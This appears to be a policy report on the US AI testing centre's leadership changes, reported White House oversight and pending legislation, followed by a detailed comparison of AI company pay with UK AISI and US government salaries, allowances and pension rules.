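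A Commerce spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk in July that Fall was stepping down. The department gave no reason and no date for a permanent successor, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head while keeping his NIST job. He was still acting head in November, so the centre had no full-time leader for at least three months.

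The reports about the White House are less certain. On 12 October The Information, a news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Its report, which CNA covered by carrying a Reuters summary, relied on an unnamed White House official. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed senior Commerce official added that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost the job.

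In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). They said the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some shift towards the White House is likely, since current officials described one in the first report and former officials did in the second. But the reports differ on how formal it was, and neither cites a published order.

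### The argument for moving closer to the White House

An official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The June export controls support this. An assessment is useless if the people deciding don't read it, and officials who work for Kratsios and Cairncross could at least show it to them. Some people told the Associated Press that working nearer to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, which it badly needs.

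The UK institute has benefited from similar links. Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Transformer considers it more influential across government than its American counterpart. Its closeness to the prime minister has not stopped it from publishing detailed and sometimes alarming results, including those from Zero Energy.

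Critics of the American move fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, saw a wider tendency to treat model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Associated Press article gives no example of the White House changing a finding, but the fear that it could will be hard to disprove as long as the findings stay unpublished.

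The order of events weakens both sides' arguments. Publication stopped in June, four months before anyone reported a move, while the centre still formally answered to NIST. Being in a standards agency had not protected its reports, so moving it out might reduce its independence less than the critics suppose. If Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to run the centre since April, as the Commerce official said, their involvement had not given it much influence over the export controls in June, which weakens the supporters' case.

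Influence that depends on individuals can also disappear when they leave. Trump's first AI czar, David Sacks, and his senior AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, both stepped down in 2026. In October Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A centre that had relied on Sacks's support would have needed a new backer within the year.

### How 18F ended

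The closure of 18F shows how quickly the US government can shut an expert unit that Congress has not established in law. 18F was a team of software developers and designers that helped federal agencies build websites and buy technology. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, created 18F within the agency in 2014 by administrative decision. On 1 March 2025, Thomas Shedd, who led GSA's technology arm, told the staff by email that the agency was eliminating the unit because it was not critical. Dozens of people lost their jobs. GSA closed 18F even though the unit brought in money by charging other agencies for its work.

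Lutnick could close the testing centre in much the same way. He has less reason to, since it does national-security work and has supporters in both parties, and OpenAI is among those asking for it to get more support. A statute would not fully protect it either. A 1998 law established the foreign-aid agency USAID as a separate body, and the Trump administration still dismantled it in 2025. But a statute does make an agency harder to close, because opponents can go to court and argue that only Congress may undo what it has enacted.

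### The proposals to put the centre into law

Obernolte wants a statute mainly for continuity. At a hearing in January he said it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up its own agency, and Kratsios said putting the centre into law was important to Trump's AI agenda, MeriTalk reported. The three proposals that followed differ over where the centre should sit and whom it could hire.

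Obernolte and four co-sponsors introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, gives the fullest version of the bill's terms, though the committee amended it again before approving it. That text would keep the centre in NIST under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and give it no power to regulate. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director and could study whether to make the centre a separate agency within the department. The study is optional in this text, although Transformer wrote that the bill calls for it.

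The bill would let the Secretary appoint up to 15 experts to the centre outside the usual laws on appointment, job classification and pay. Their salaries would have a ceiling linked to the vice president's. These 15 appear to be in addition to NIST's existing 15. Fifteen would be a large share of a centre with fewer than 70 staff, but not of the much larger one Obernolte wants, which helps explain why he tried to remove the limit.

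The same text would do little to prevent a repeat of 2026. It gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director "may" publish assessments, so the choice rests with someone the Secretary can replace. Information from companies would stay secret unless they agreed to release it. But the text would give the centre a way to influence the White House without moving there. The director would have a seat in any interagency White House process on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and to Kratsios's office. These provisions would probably help the centre more than an informal reporting line, because they would still apply after Kratsios left.

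The section of H.R. 9363 that creates the centre would also expire, ending five years after it became law, although the bill authorises money through the 2032 fiscal year. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, with most of the 2032 fiscal year remaining.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, is more ambitious. It would write the centre into law as part of the Commerce Department and fund it at $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also take the centre out of NIST, according to Transformer. The centre would gain standing within the department but lose NIST's special permission to hire experts. Instead, the draft would let it pay "critical technical experts" more than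 the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The earliest proposal is S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republican senator Todd Young introduced on 26 February with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. It would keep the centre in NIST, give it the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, and have NIST's director carry out its legal duties. This is close to Kratsios's view in January that the centre should concentrate on standards. The bill would also raise NIST's limit on special expert appointments from 15 to 30 and extend its authority to make them, which otherwise expires in 2027, to the end of 2035. These posts would belong to NIST as a whole, so the centre would have to compete for them with NIST's other laboratories.

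S. 3952 also has a confidentiality rule that could limit White House control. Only the centre and the company could see material the company had supplied voluntarily and marked confidential. NIST's director could share combined, anonymised information with other agencies. An official in Kratsios's office who wanted details of a particular model would apparently have to ask its developer.

All three proposals keep the centre in the Commerce Department, but other plans would give important testing to the security agencies. Trump's June executive order asked the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified benchmarks for frontier models, as Lau and colleagues report. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make pre-release review by the NSA compulsory. MeriTalk's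 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that before releasing a model, developers would have to wait up to 60 days and generally follow the NSA's recommendations.

The NSA already has cleared staff and secure computers. If review were compulsory, testing would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. But an intelligence agency has little reason to publish its results, so the public would learn even less than it does now. The Commerce centre could be left writing standards while the NSA ran the most important tests.

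### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No proposal to put the centre into law had passed the House by late November. H.R. 9363 had gone furthest. The science committee approved it 29–0 in June, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, but by mid-September it had not reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He hoped to combine the bill with related ones for a vote in December.

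The Great American AI Act might have had to go through as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its authors split it into 11. Rules for frontier developers went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced in July. The dispute is over how far that act would override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's office published a summary on 19 November of a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but that there was still no matching bill text a week later.

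S. 3952 seems to have stalled. As of May, the unofficial tracker congress.wiki showed no progress since the bill's introduction.

Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January. The newspaper gives the centre's funding as $100 million a year, which matches the June draft and is five times the amount in H.R. 9363. Either the combined bill restores the larger sum or the newspaper was describing the old draft.

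Bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The science committee's unanimous vote suggests that a bill to establish the centre could return quickly. It might also provide more money, since Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to lead the committee, has supported the larger budget. But the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until such a bill becomes law, the Commerce Secretary can move or close the centre on his own authority.

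## How far AI company pay exceeds government pay, and how much that matters

Government AI safety institutes have to recruit from the same small group of researchers as the AI companies. At Britain's AISI, staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic advertises research jobs in London from £250,000, and company researchers also receive stock that can be worth several times their salary. Governments could afford to close some of the salary gap but not the stock gap, so an institute depends on good researchers who will accept much less money. The British experience suggests that enough of them exist to staff a small institute if the job has other attractions.

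### Salaries

Anthropic is the easiest company to compare with AISI, because it publishes salary ranges and hires in the same city. Its closest match to AISI's work is a post in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) lists a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, or 1.7 to 1.9 times AISI's ceiling. Jobs building new models can pay far more. *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, also for London, lists £260,000 to £630,000, and the top of that range is 4.3 times the ceiling. These figures exclude stock. AISI's generous pension contribution narrows the difference slightly.

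Junior staff's pay is harder to compare. AISI's first job adverts, in late 2023, listed salaries from £85,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. Anthropic's £260,000 is about three times as much, but the adverts are more than two years apart, and Anthropic wanted "significant software engineering experience", which someone on £85,000 may not have.

The highest salary on the General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale, was $195,200 in 2025, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 paper. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Anthropic has advertised $315,000 to $340,000, at least 1.6 times the General Schedule maximum, for a job that calls for some familiarity with AI safety research, and $340,000 to $425,000 for a more specialised research post.

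The companies' support staff can also earn as much as government researchers. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* mentions a May 2024 advert for an administrative business partner at Anthropic, paying $140,000 to $190,000 plus stock. AISI's ceiling for specialists below senior level is £145,000, or about $195,000. An American administrator at a company could therefore earn nearly that much before counting stock.

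Google DeepMind, which is based in London and competes directly with AISI for staff, has been less open about pay. The Stack looked at its adverts in 2023 and found the pay described only as "competitive".

### Stock and total pay

At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The average covers about 4,000 people, including many who are not researchers, and excludes salaries. A few very large grants could pull it well above what a typical employee received. Salvador and colleagues write that even the median software engineer in the industry earns over $500,000. Their figure comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and it probably includes stock, so it shouldn't be compared with a government salary as if both were cash.

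The most famous offers go to very few people. Wilkins's *Well Stocked* describes companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and sometimes more than a billion, to poach leading experts from one another. Meta reportedly offered up to $1.5 billion to new members of its superintelligence team. No government will compete on pay for those researchers, but most people an institute wants to hire will never receive such an offer.

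Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. This wealth built up over several years as the company's value soared, so it isn't comparable with a year's pay.

The staff also share this wealth unequally, which the average doesn't show. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million and as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the median employee would have around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The research firm Sacra, counting only stock that people already own outright, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at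 least $1 million. International Business Times Australia notes that both firms used models because Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose what individuals hold.

### What it costs to leave

Company stock usually vests, which means that employees earn it gradually and lose the unearned part if they leave early. Anthropic uses two main kinds of stock pay. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions. For most of Anthropic's units, the conditions were four years of service and the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record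 IPO*. New investors paid $83 a share at the listing.

Stock options make it very expensive to leave a company that is growing quickly. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now, on average, have about $66 million of stock once all of it vests. If the options vest evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after two would give up about $33 million. Two years at AISI's maximum pay would bring in £290,000, or about $390,000.

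Few candidates face a loss that large. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and someone who joins now gets stock at a much higher price. For a new grant to grow 66-fold, a company worth $1.5 trillion would have to reach nearly $100 trillion. For a new recruit, the value of each year's grant, as in the OpenAI average, is a better measure of the loss. By that measure, two years in government would cost an average OpenAI employee about $3 million in stock, plus the difference in salary.

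Vesting also affects when people are free to move. An engineer halfway through a large grant has a strong reason to wait that a new graduate, with no stock to lose, does not have. OpenAI has dropped its rule that new staff must wait six months before any stock vests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Its recruits therefore start to build up stock straight away, which gives an institute less time to hire them before they have stock to lose.

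The listing could nevertheless make some people easier to hire. Before it, Anthropic's staff could sell shares only occasionally, such as in a sale the company arranged in April 2026 at $25.91 a share (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). Now many of them can sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Someone with several million dollars in savings can live on a civil-service salary. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so even ten such recruits would matter. But they would lose their unvested stock, and an institute may require them to sell the rest.

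### What an institute could afford to match

The institutes cannot fully match AI company pay on their present budgets. Paying 50 researchers $1 million each would cost the US centre $50 million a year, five times its $10 million appropriation. Even $1 million is less than OpenAI's average stock grant, which comes on top of salary. The UK's AISI has more money but also more researchers. Paying 100 of them $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than its current budget of about $88 million.

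The UK government could find the money to match salaries alone if it wanted to. Raising 100 people from £145,000 to the £250,000 at the bottom of Anthropic's London ranges would cost £10.5 million a year, or 16% of AISI's £66 million. The real cost would be higher, since many staff earn less than £145,000 and employers also pay tax and pension contributions. The main obstacle would be political, because ministers would have to defend the salaries to the rest of the civil service.

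The US centre couldn't do the same. Fifty people at $315,000 each, the bottom of Anthropic's lower dollar salary range, would cost $15.75 million. That is slightly more than the centre's total funding this year, including its temporary loan. With the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants for it, the centre could afford those salaries, but its pay would still fall far short once stock is counted.

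### What the institutes offer instead

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises benefits that a company can't easily copy. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, and direct influence on how governments handle frontier AI. AISI also promises early responsibility and freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product. A researcher at one company can usually study only that company's unreleased models in any depth, so the chance to compare several is an attraction.

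These attractions have limits. AISI's staff do not learn how the companies trained the models. They have opportunities to publish, but The Indian Express notes that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Someone who wants to build an academic reputation should ask before joining which results they will be able to publish under their own name.

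A government can also withdraw these attractions suddenly. When the US administration halted the testing centre's publications in June 2026, it removed one of the best reasons for a researcher to take the pay cut. After Collin Burns's brief appointment that spring, another company researcher would want some assurance that the job would last.

Some people who have joined AISI call it a "tour of duty". A limited term reduces the financial loss and makes it easier to return to a company or university. The job may also bring a financial benefit later. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter, told The Stack that people who obtain a security clearance in government can become more valuable to later employers.

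Governments' public mission also gives them only a limited advantage in recruiting. Anthropic tells recruits that it exists to make AI safe. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, it also asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. It has encouraged staff to give stock to charity and matched their pledges. A public-spirited researcher could conclude that donating a few million dollars to safety research would achieve more than two years of work in Whitehall. An institute has to persuade such people that they would do more good by working in government.

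### Who has joined and who has left

Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024. He explains his decision in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed a clear account of the risks while the research caught up. He also believed technical people close to policy were even scarcer than safety researchers in companies. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him to choose AISI. He was also uneasy that safety work inside a company could speed up AI progress as well as make it safer, and was relieved to leave that behind. A higher salary at AISI would not have changed most of these reasons.

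Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads its red team. At a large company he might well have waited longer to lead such a team. Jade Leung, already the prime minister's AI adviser, gained further influence over policy in September 2026, when the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

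The New York Times article goes further, saying many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages, but it doesn't say how many or whether they had firm offers. People who turn down an institute rarely explain why in public, so most known cases are of people who accepted. Irving made his choice in December 2023, before the largest jumps in AI pay, and someone in his position today would probably give up more.

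People have left for reasons other than company pay. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls AISI his favourite job so far but says he is moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and starting a non-profit research organisation. AISI's careers page now lists Yarin Gal, a professor, as a former research director. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founding members, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a technology adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Stays of about two years are to be expected when people join for a tour of duty, and an institute has to plan for them.

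Other departures may have more to do with stress. A Financial Times investigation, which the Russian newspaper Kommersant summarised in 2026, found that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress. Tight schedules for testing unreleased models, and fear of what those models could do, had lowered morale. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you work on the world's most important problem can make the culture stressful and sometimes toxic. The access and sense of mission that attract people to AISI may therefore also exhaust them. Higher pay would do little to prevent that, but more staff and longer testing periods might help.

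### Experiments on pay and public service

If institutes paid more, they might attract people who care about the money and not about the work. Economists have tested whether higher pay has this effect in two large recruitment drives for public jobs unrelated to AI.

In 2011 a Mexican government programme was hiring about 350 people to work on community development in some of the country's poorest municipalities. For *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi had the programme advertise a wage of 5,000 pesos a month at randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on an intelligence test, had earned more in their previous jobs and showed no less interest in public service. Candidates offered the higher wage were also about 15 percentage points more likely to accept. The economists estimated that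 a 1% increase in the wage would raise the number of people willing to take the job by about 2%.

Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, studied career prospects instead of pay. Zambia's government was recruiting community health assistants, a new post, in 48 districts. Recruitment posters stressed the chance of promotion in a randomly chosen half of the districts and service to the community in the rest. Everyone hired had the same pay and prospects, so any differences in performance came from who had applied and whom the selection panels had picked. The career posters attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but the most able applicants cared as much about helping others as those in the other districts, and the panels mostly chose the able ones. Compared with the other districts, these recruits made 29% more home visits, and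 the share of underweight children in the areas they served fell by a quarter.

Both results are evidence against keeping pay or prospects poor to attract only committed applicants. They probably apply to AI institutes on this point, since AISI also tests its applicants and can reject those with the wrong motives or too little skill. The Zambian result also supports advertising early responsibility as a career benefit as well as a form of service. But the health assistants could be promoted within their own ministry, whereas an AISI researcher's next job may be at a company whose models AISI tests, which could make career-minded recruits leave sooner.

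The Mexican estimate of how recruitment responds to pay doesn't apply to AISI. Both wages in the experiment were above what most local workers earned, and the higher was only a third more than the lower. A rise of a third would take AISI's maximum salary to about £193,000, still well below Anthropic's lowest advertised London salary. The experiment doesn't show how many more researchers would accept a job that went from paying much less than its competitors to paying somewhat less. It also didn't measure recruits' performance in the job, so it can't show whether higher pay led to better work.

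### Is pay the main obstacle?

There is a good case that the pay gap matters. Anthropic told investors that competition for qualified staff was exceptionally intense and had escalated significantly, according to The Free Press Journal, and Michael Kratsios told Congress much the same in July. A government salary also limits who can afford to apply, even among people who believe in the work. A parent with a mortgage and unvested stock may turn down a £100,000 job in London that a single graduate might readily accept. If only the young and the already rich can afford the job, the institute will lack experienced mid-career people, who are often the ones able to lead a team.

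The opposing view is that once pay is high enough for a comfortable life, slow hiring and low standing put off more people than pay does. Salvador and colleagues list slow hiring, uncompetitive pay and unattractive jobs as separate barriers, and note that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission or its start-up atmosphere. They also report that the US Tech Force, a new programme of one- to two-year government posts for about 1,000 technologists, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This shows that many technologists will consider a short government post, although expressing interest takes little effort and probably few of the 35,000 can test frontier models.

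Comparing the two institutes supports the second view, at least partly. AISI's pay ceiling of about $195,000 is almost the same as the General Schedule's limit of $195,200, and the US centre can use a special authority to pay a few experts more. Yet AISI has over 100 technical staff, while the US centre appears to have fewer than 70 staff of all kinds. The pay limit can't explain that difference. The US centre's small budget explains much of it, and its changes of leadership and halt to publication probably didn't help. American researchers may also have better-paid alternatives than British ones, but Anthropic's alignment salary in London is worth at least $335,000, about the same as the salary for the comparable job it advertised in dollars.

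Pay may still matter despite this comparison. AISI's pay ceiling is far above an ordinary civil-service salary for the same grade, and the institute might have recruited few of its researchers without the extra money. But the comparison suggests that a government already paying about $195,000 should fix problems with its institute's budget, leadership and freedom to publish before it spends heavily on raising the pay limit for everyone. Higher salaries would then help most in the few senior posts that an institute has tried and failed to fill.

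## Building a pay package within government rules

AISI pays its most senior specialists nearly twice the base salary for their civil-service grade. They are on ordinary grades and receive the base salary plus a technical talent allowance, paid monthly with their salary. AISI keeps these posts outside the pay framework for the government's other digital and data specialists, whose allowances are much smaller. The US centre uses broad pay bands under a legal cap, and the EU's AI Office has to use the EU's standard pay scales.

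### How AISI makes up a salary

The newest scale comes from AISI's job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which sought researchers and engineers and closed on 30 September 2026. The last column of the table gives the base salaries from the previous scale, which AISI used in 2025.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Base salary in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £35,720 |
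| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £42,495 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £55,805 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £68,770 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £68,770 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary and differ only in the allowance. AISI can therefore pay an outstanding researcher more without finding a vacancy at a higher grade or putting that person in charge of a team.

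The older figures come from AISI's *Research Scientist*, an advert for its Strategic Awareness team. A Level 7 researcher then received £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance (53% of the total). The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the total is unchanged. The same happened at every other level. An AISI advert from 2024 already gave the range of £85,000 to £135,000 for Levels 4 to 6.

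New recruits are therefore getting the same offers as two years ago, although prices have risen. By contrast, the median civil-service salary rose by 6% in the year to April 2026 (Markson 2026, *Civil Service Statistics*). The adverts don't show how pay has changed for people already at AISI. Anyone negotiating an offer should ask whether a rise in the base salary will reduce the allowance.

### Why the posts sit outside the digital pay framework

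Departments can already pay technologists more by adopting the Government Digital, Data and Cyber Pay Framework, which gives people in hard-to-fill roles an allowance based on an assessment of their skills. According to PublicTechnology's *Whitehall digital pay framework is ‘being revalorised to meet market trends’*, these allowances went up to £10,000 a year at the time. AISI's allowances are larger, starting at £25,150.

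AISI justifies the exception by saying it needs expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. This is reasonable, because a framework built around jobs that exist in many departments has no obvious place for someone who designs automated attacks on language models.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) limits the increase in a department's pay bill for staff below the senior civil service to 3.5%. Allowances paid under the digital framework don't count towards that limit, but other new or increased allowances do. Unless AISI has a separate agreement, a larger technical talent allowance outside the framework would leave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with less money for everyone else's pay rises.

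The department can ask to exceed the limit. It has to prove with data that its recruitment or retention problems are exceptional, that they severely threaten its work, and that pay is a bigger cause than other faults in the organisation. Savings elsewhere must cover the cost in the medium term. AISI might find the role of pay hard to prove, because it prefers an empty post to a mediocre hire, which makes its vacancies weak evidence that the salary is too low.

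Officials can use a quicker procedure, without a minister's approval, to give higher pay rises to specialist groups of fewer than 500 people. These rises must be less than one percentage point above the normal limit, or just under 4.5% in total. For someone on £145,000, 4.5% would be about £6,500. This is enough to keep pay from falling further behind, but it would make little difference to a candidate with an offer from Anthropic.

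### What the allowance does for the employer

An allowance lets a department respond to market salaries without changing the base salary for a grade. If AISI raised the base salary for its researchers' grade, officials at the same grade elsewhere in the department could ask for the same raise. The department can justify a separate allowance as payment for scarce technical skills.

An allowance is also easier to take away. An employer may want to withdraw it if the shortage of AI evaluators eases or the researcher moves to a job that doesn't need those skills. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* describes the department's digital allowance as non-contractual, which makes it easier to change than a salary. AISI's adverts don't specify whether its own allowance is contractual. A recruit whose allowance is nearly half of total pay should get its status confirmed in writing, along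 with how often AISI reviews it and how much notice AISI gives before cutting it.

The AI Security Institute explains on its careers page that the allowance is part of the salary and that staff may spend it however they like, presumably because candidates had assumed from its name that it was a training budget or an expense account.

### What the allowance costs the employee

The employer contributes 28.97% of base salary to the pension and nothing on the allowance. On the 2025 scale, the contribution for a Level 7 researcher was about £19,900, but it would have been about £42,000 if it had applied to the full £145,000 of salary and allowance. The 2026 scale keeps the same total but raises the base salary, which increases the contribution by about £1,700 a year, to about £21,600.

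The remaining £20,400 gap would not have gone into a personal account for the researcher, because the main civil-service scheme instead promises a pension for life. Each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay to the annual pension. A Level 7 researcher earns about £1,730 of annual pension for each year at AISI. If the allowance counted as pensionable pay, the figure would be about £3,360. Staff also pay no pension contributions on the allowance, so they take home slightly more while they work there.

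The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, has found that the civil service pension closes around half of the pay gap with the private sector. AISI's package gives up much of that advantage. This is a real loss for a researcher who wants a government career, but a much smaller one for a 28-year-old who plans to leave after two years and would rather have cash. People who leave the scheme with less than two years' service may get no pension at all, since they normally receive a refund of their own contributions or transfer the money elsewhere.

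Governments can make such allowances pensionable. Welsh Government's *Digital Data and Technology (DDaT) allowances* describes one that is, even though it is non-contractual. According to the Civil Service Pension Scheme's *Annex 10B general description of which elements of remuneration are pensionable* (2025), employers must refer any proposed pensionable allowance to the Cabinet Office, and past ones have usually been permanent and tied to particular posts. Even if AISI had 100 researchers at Level 7, making their allowances pensionable would cost about £2 million a year, or 3% of its £66 million budget. The real cost would be lower because most of its researchers earn less. Letting recruits choose between the larger pension and more cash would suit both kinds of recruit, though it would need new approvals.

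Candidates should check the pension figures in any advert. One AISI advert for research scientists lists a total salary of £85,000 and a pension contribution of £24,624, or 28.97% of that total. The contribution would be half as much, £12,311, if calculated on the base salary listed in the same advert. The department's recruitment system probably applied the standard percentage to the total, as it would for an ordinary civil servant.

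### Whether the Treasury explains the £145,000 ceiling

Very high salaries in central government need approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending. When AISI began hiring, the threshold was £150,000, according to HM Treasury's *Senior Pay Guidance 2023* (2023), and AISI's salary ceiling was £145,000.

The pay scale suggests that this was deliberate. Levels 3 to 6 each cover a range of £10,000, and each starts £20,000 above the one before. On the same pattern, Level 7 would run from £145,000 to £155,000 and cross the threshold halfway, but it is a single figure instead. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another reason for the scale to stop where it does.

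The approval threshold can't explain why AISI's salary ceiling is still £145,000. Markson (2025), in *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*, reported that the threshold had risen to £174,000. More than a year later, AISI was still advertising £145,000. It could offer £29,000 more without the Chief Secretary's approval, although the department's pay-bill limit would still apply. A salary of £174,000 would be a 20% rise for the people who are hardest to replace, but it would still be well below the £250,000 at which Anthropic's London research salaries start.

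Nor is the threshold a maximum. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) states that the controls "do not cap remuneration packages", and that scrutiny increases with the amount. The process works as follows:

- The department's most senior official responsible for spending must approve the case before it goes to the centre of government, which should have at least three weeks to decide.
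- Allowances count towards the £174,000. Above that level a department should not normally offer them without an exceptional business reason, so the method AISI relies on becomes harder to use.
- Bonuses count separately, and one above £25,000 needs its own approval.
- Once the Chief Secretary has approved the pay for a role, the department can appoint a successor on up to 5% more without asking again.
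- A public body that expects several such appointments can ask for delegated authority, usually for a fixed period and with a limit on numbers or cost.

The Treasury sometimes approves a higher pay range in case an exceptional candidate appears, but it forbids departments to advertise that range. AISI says only that "most offers" fall between £65,000 and £145,000. It may already have paid a few people more, and readers could not tell from its adverts.

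Secondments, in which the home employer keeps the employment contract, are another way to stay under the threshold. If a private employer keeps paying the whole salary, the government doesn't need Treasury approval. If the government reimburses part of the salary, only that part counts towards the threshold. In the Treasury's example, a public body reimburses £100,000 of a full-time secondee's £250,000 salary and needs no approval. Secondments are cheap for the government, but an AI company that pays a government tester's salary creates a conflict of interest, which pay rules cannot resolve.

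AISI's leaders consider the current pay package unfinished. In 2026 the institute advertised for a Pay and Reward Lead, whose tasks include the technical allowance, retention, and "non-standard reward approaches". The advert calls these top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer.

### When managers earn less than researchers

AISI's deputy director for talent and operations sits on its executive committee. The advertised salary in spring 2026 was £81,000 to £117,800. A researcher at Level 4, the second-lowest level on the technical scale, earns more than the bottom of that range, and every researcher at Level 6 earns more than the top.

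Pensions narrow the difference, because the deputy director's whole salary is pensionable. Including the employer's contribution, a deputy director's package is worth about £104,500 at the minimum salary and about £151,900 at the maximum. Researchers' packages range from about £98,700 at the bottom of Level 4 to £166,600 at Level 7. Once pensions are counted, the best-paid deputy director receives more than some researchers at Level 6.

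Bonuses are too small to make up the rest. The *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service pay award 2025/26* caps bonus funding at 3.3% of the senior pay bill. If that money were shared in proportion to salary, a deputy director on £117,800 would get about £3,900.

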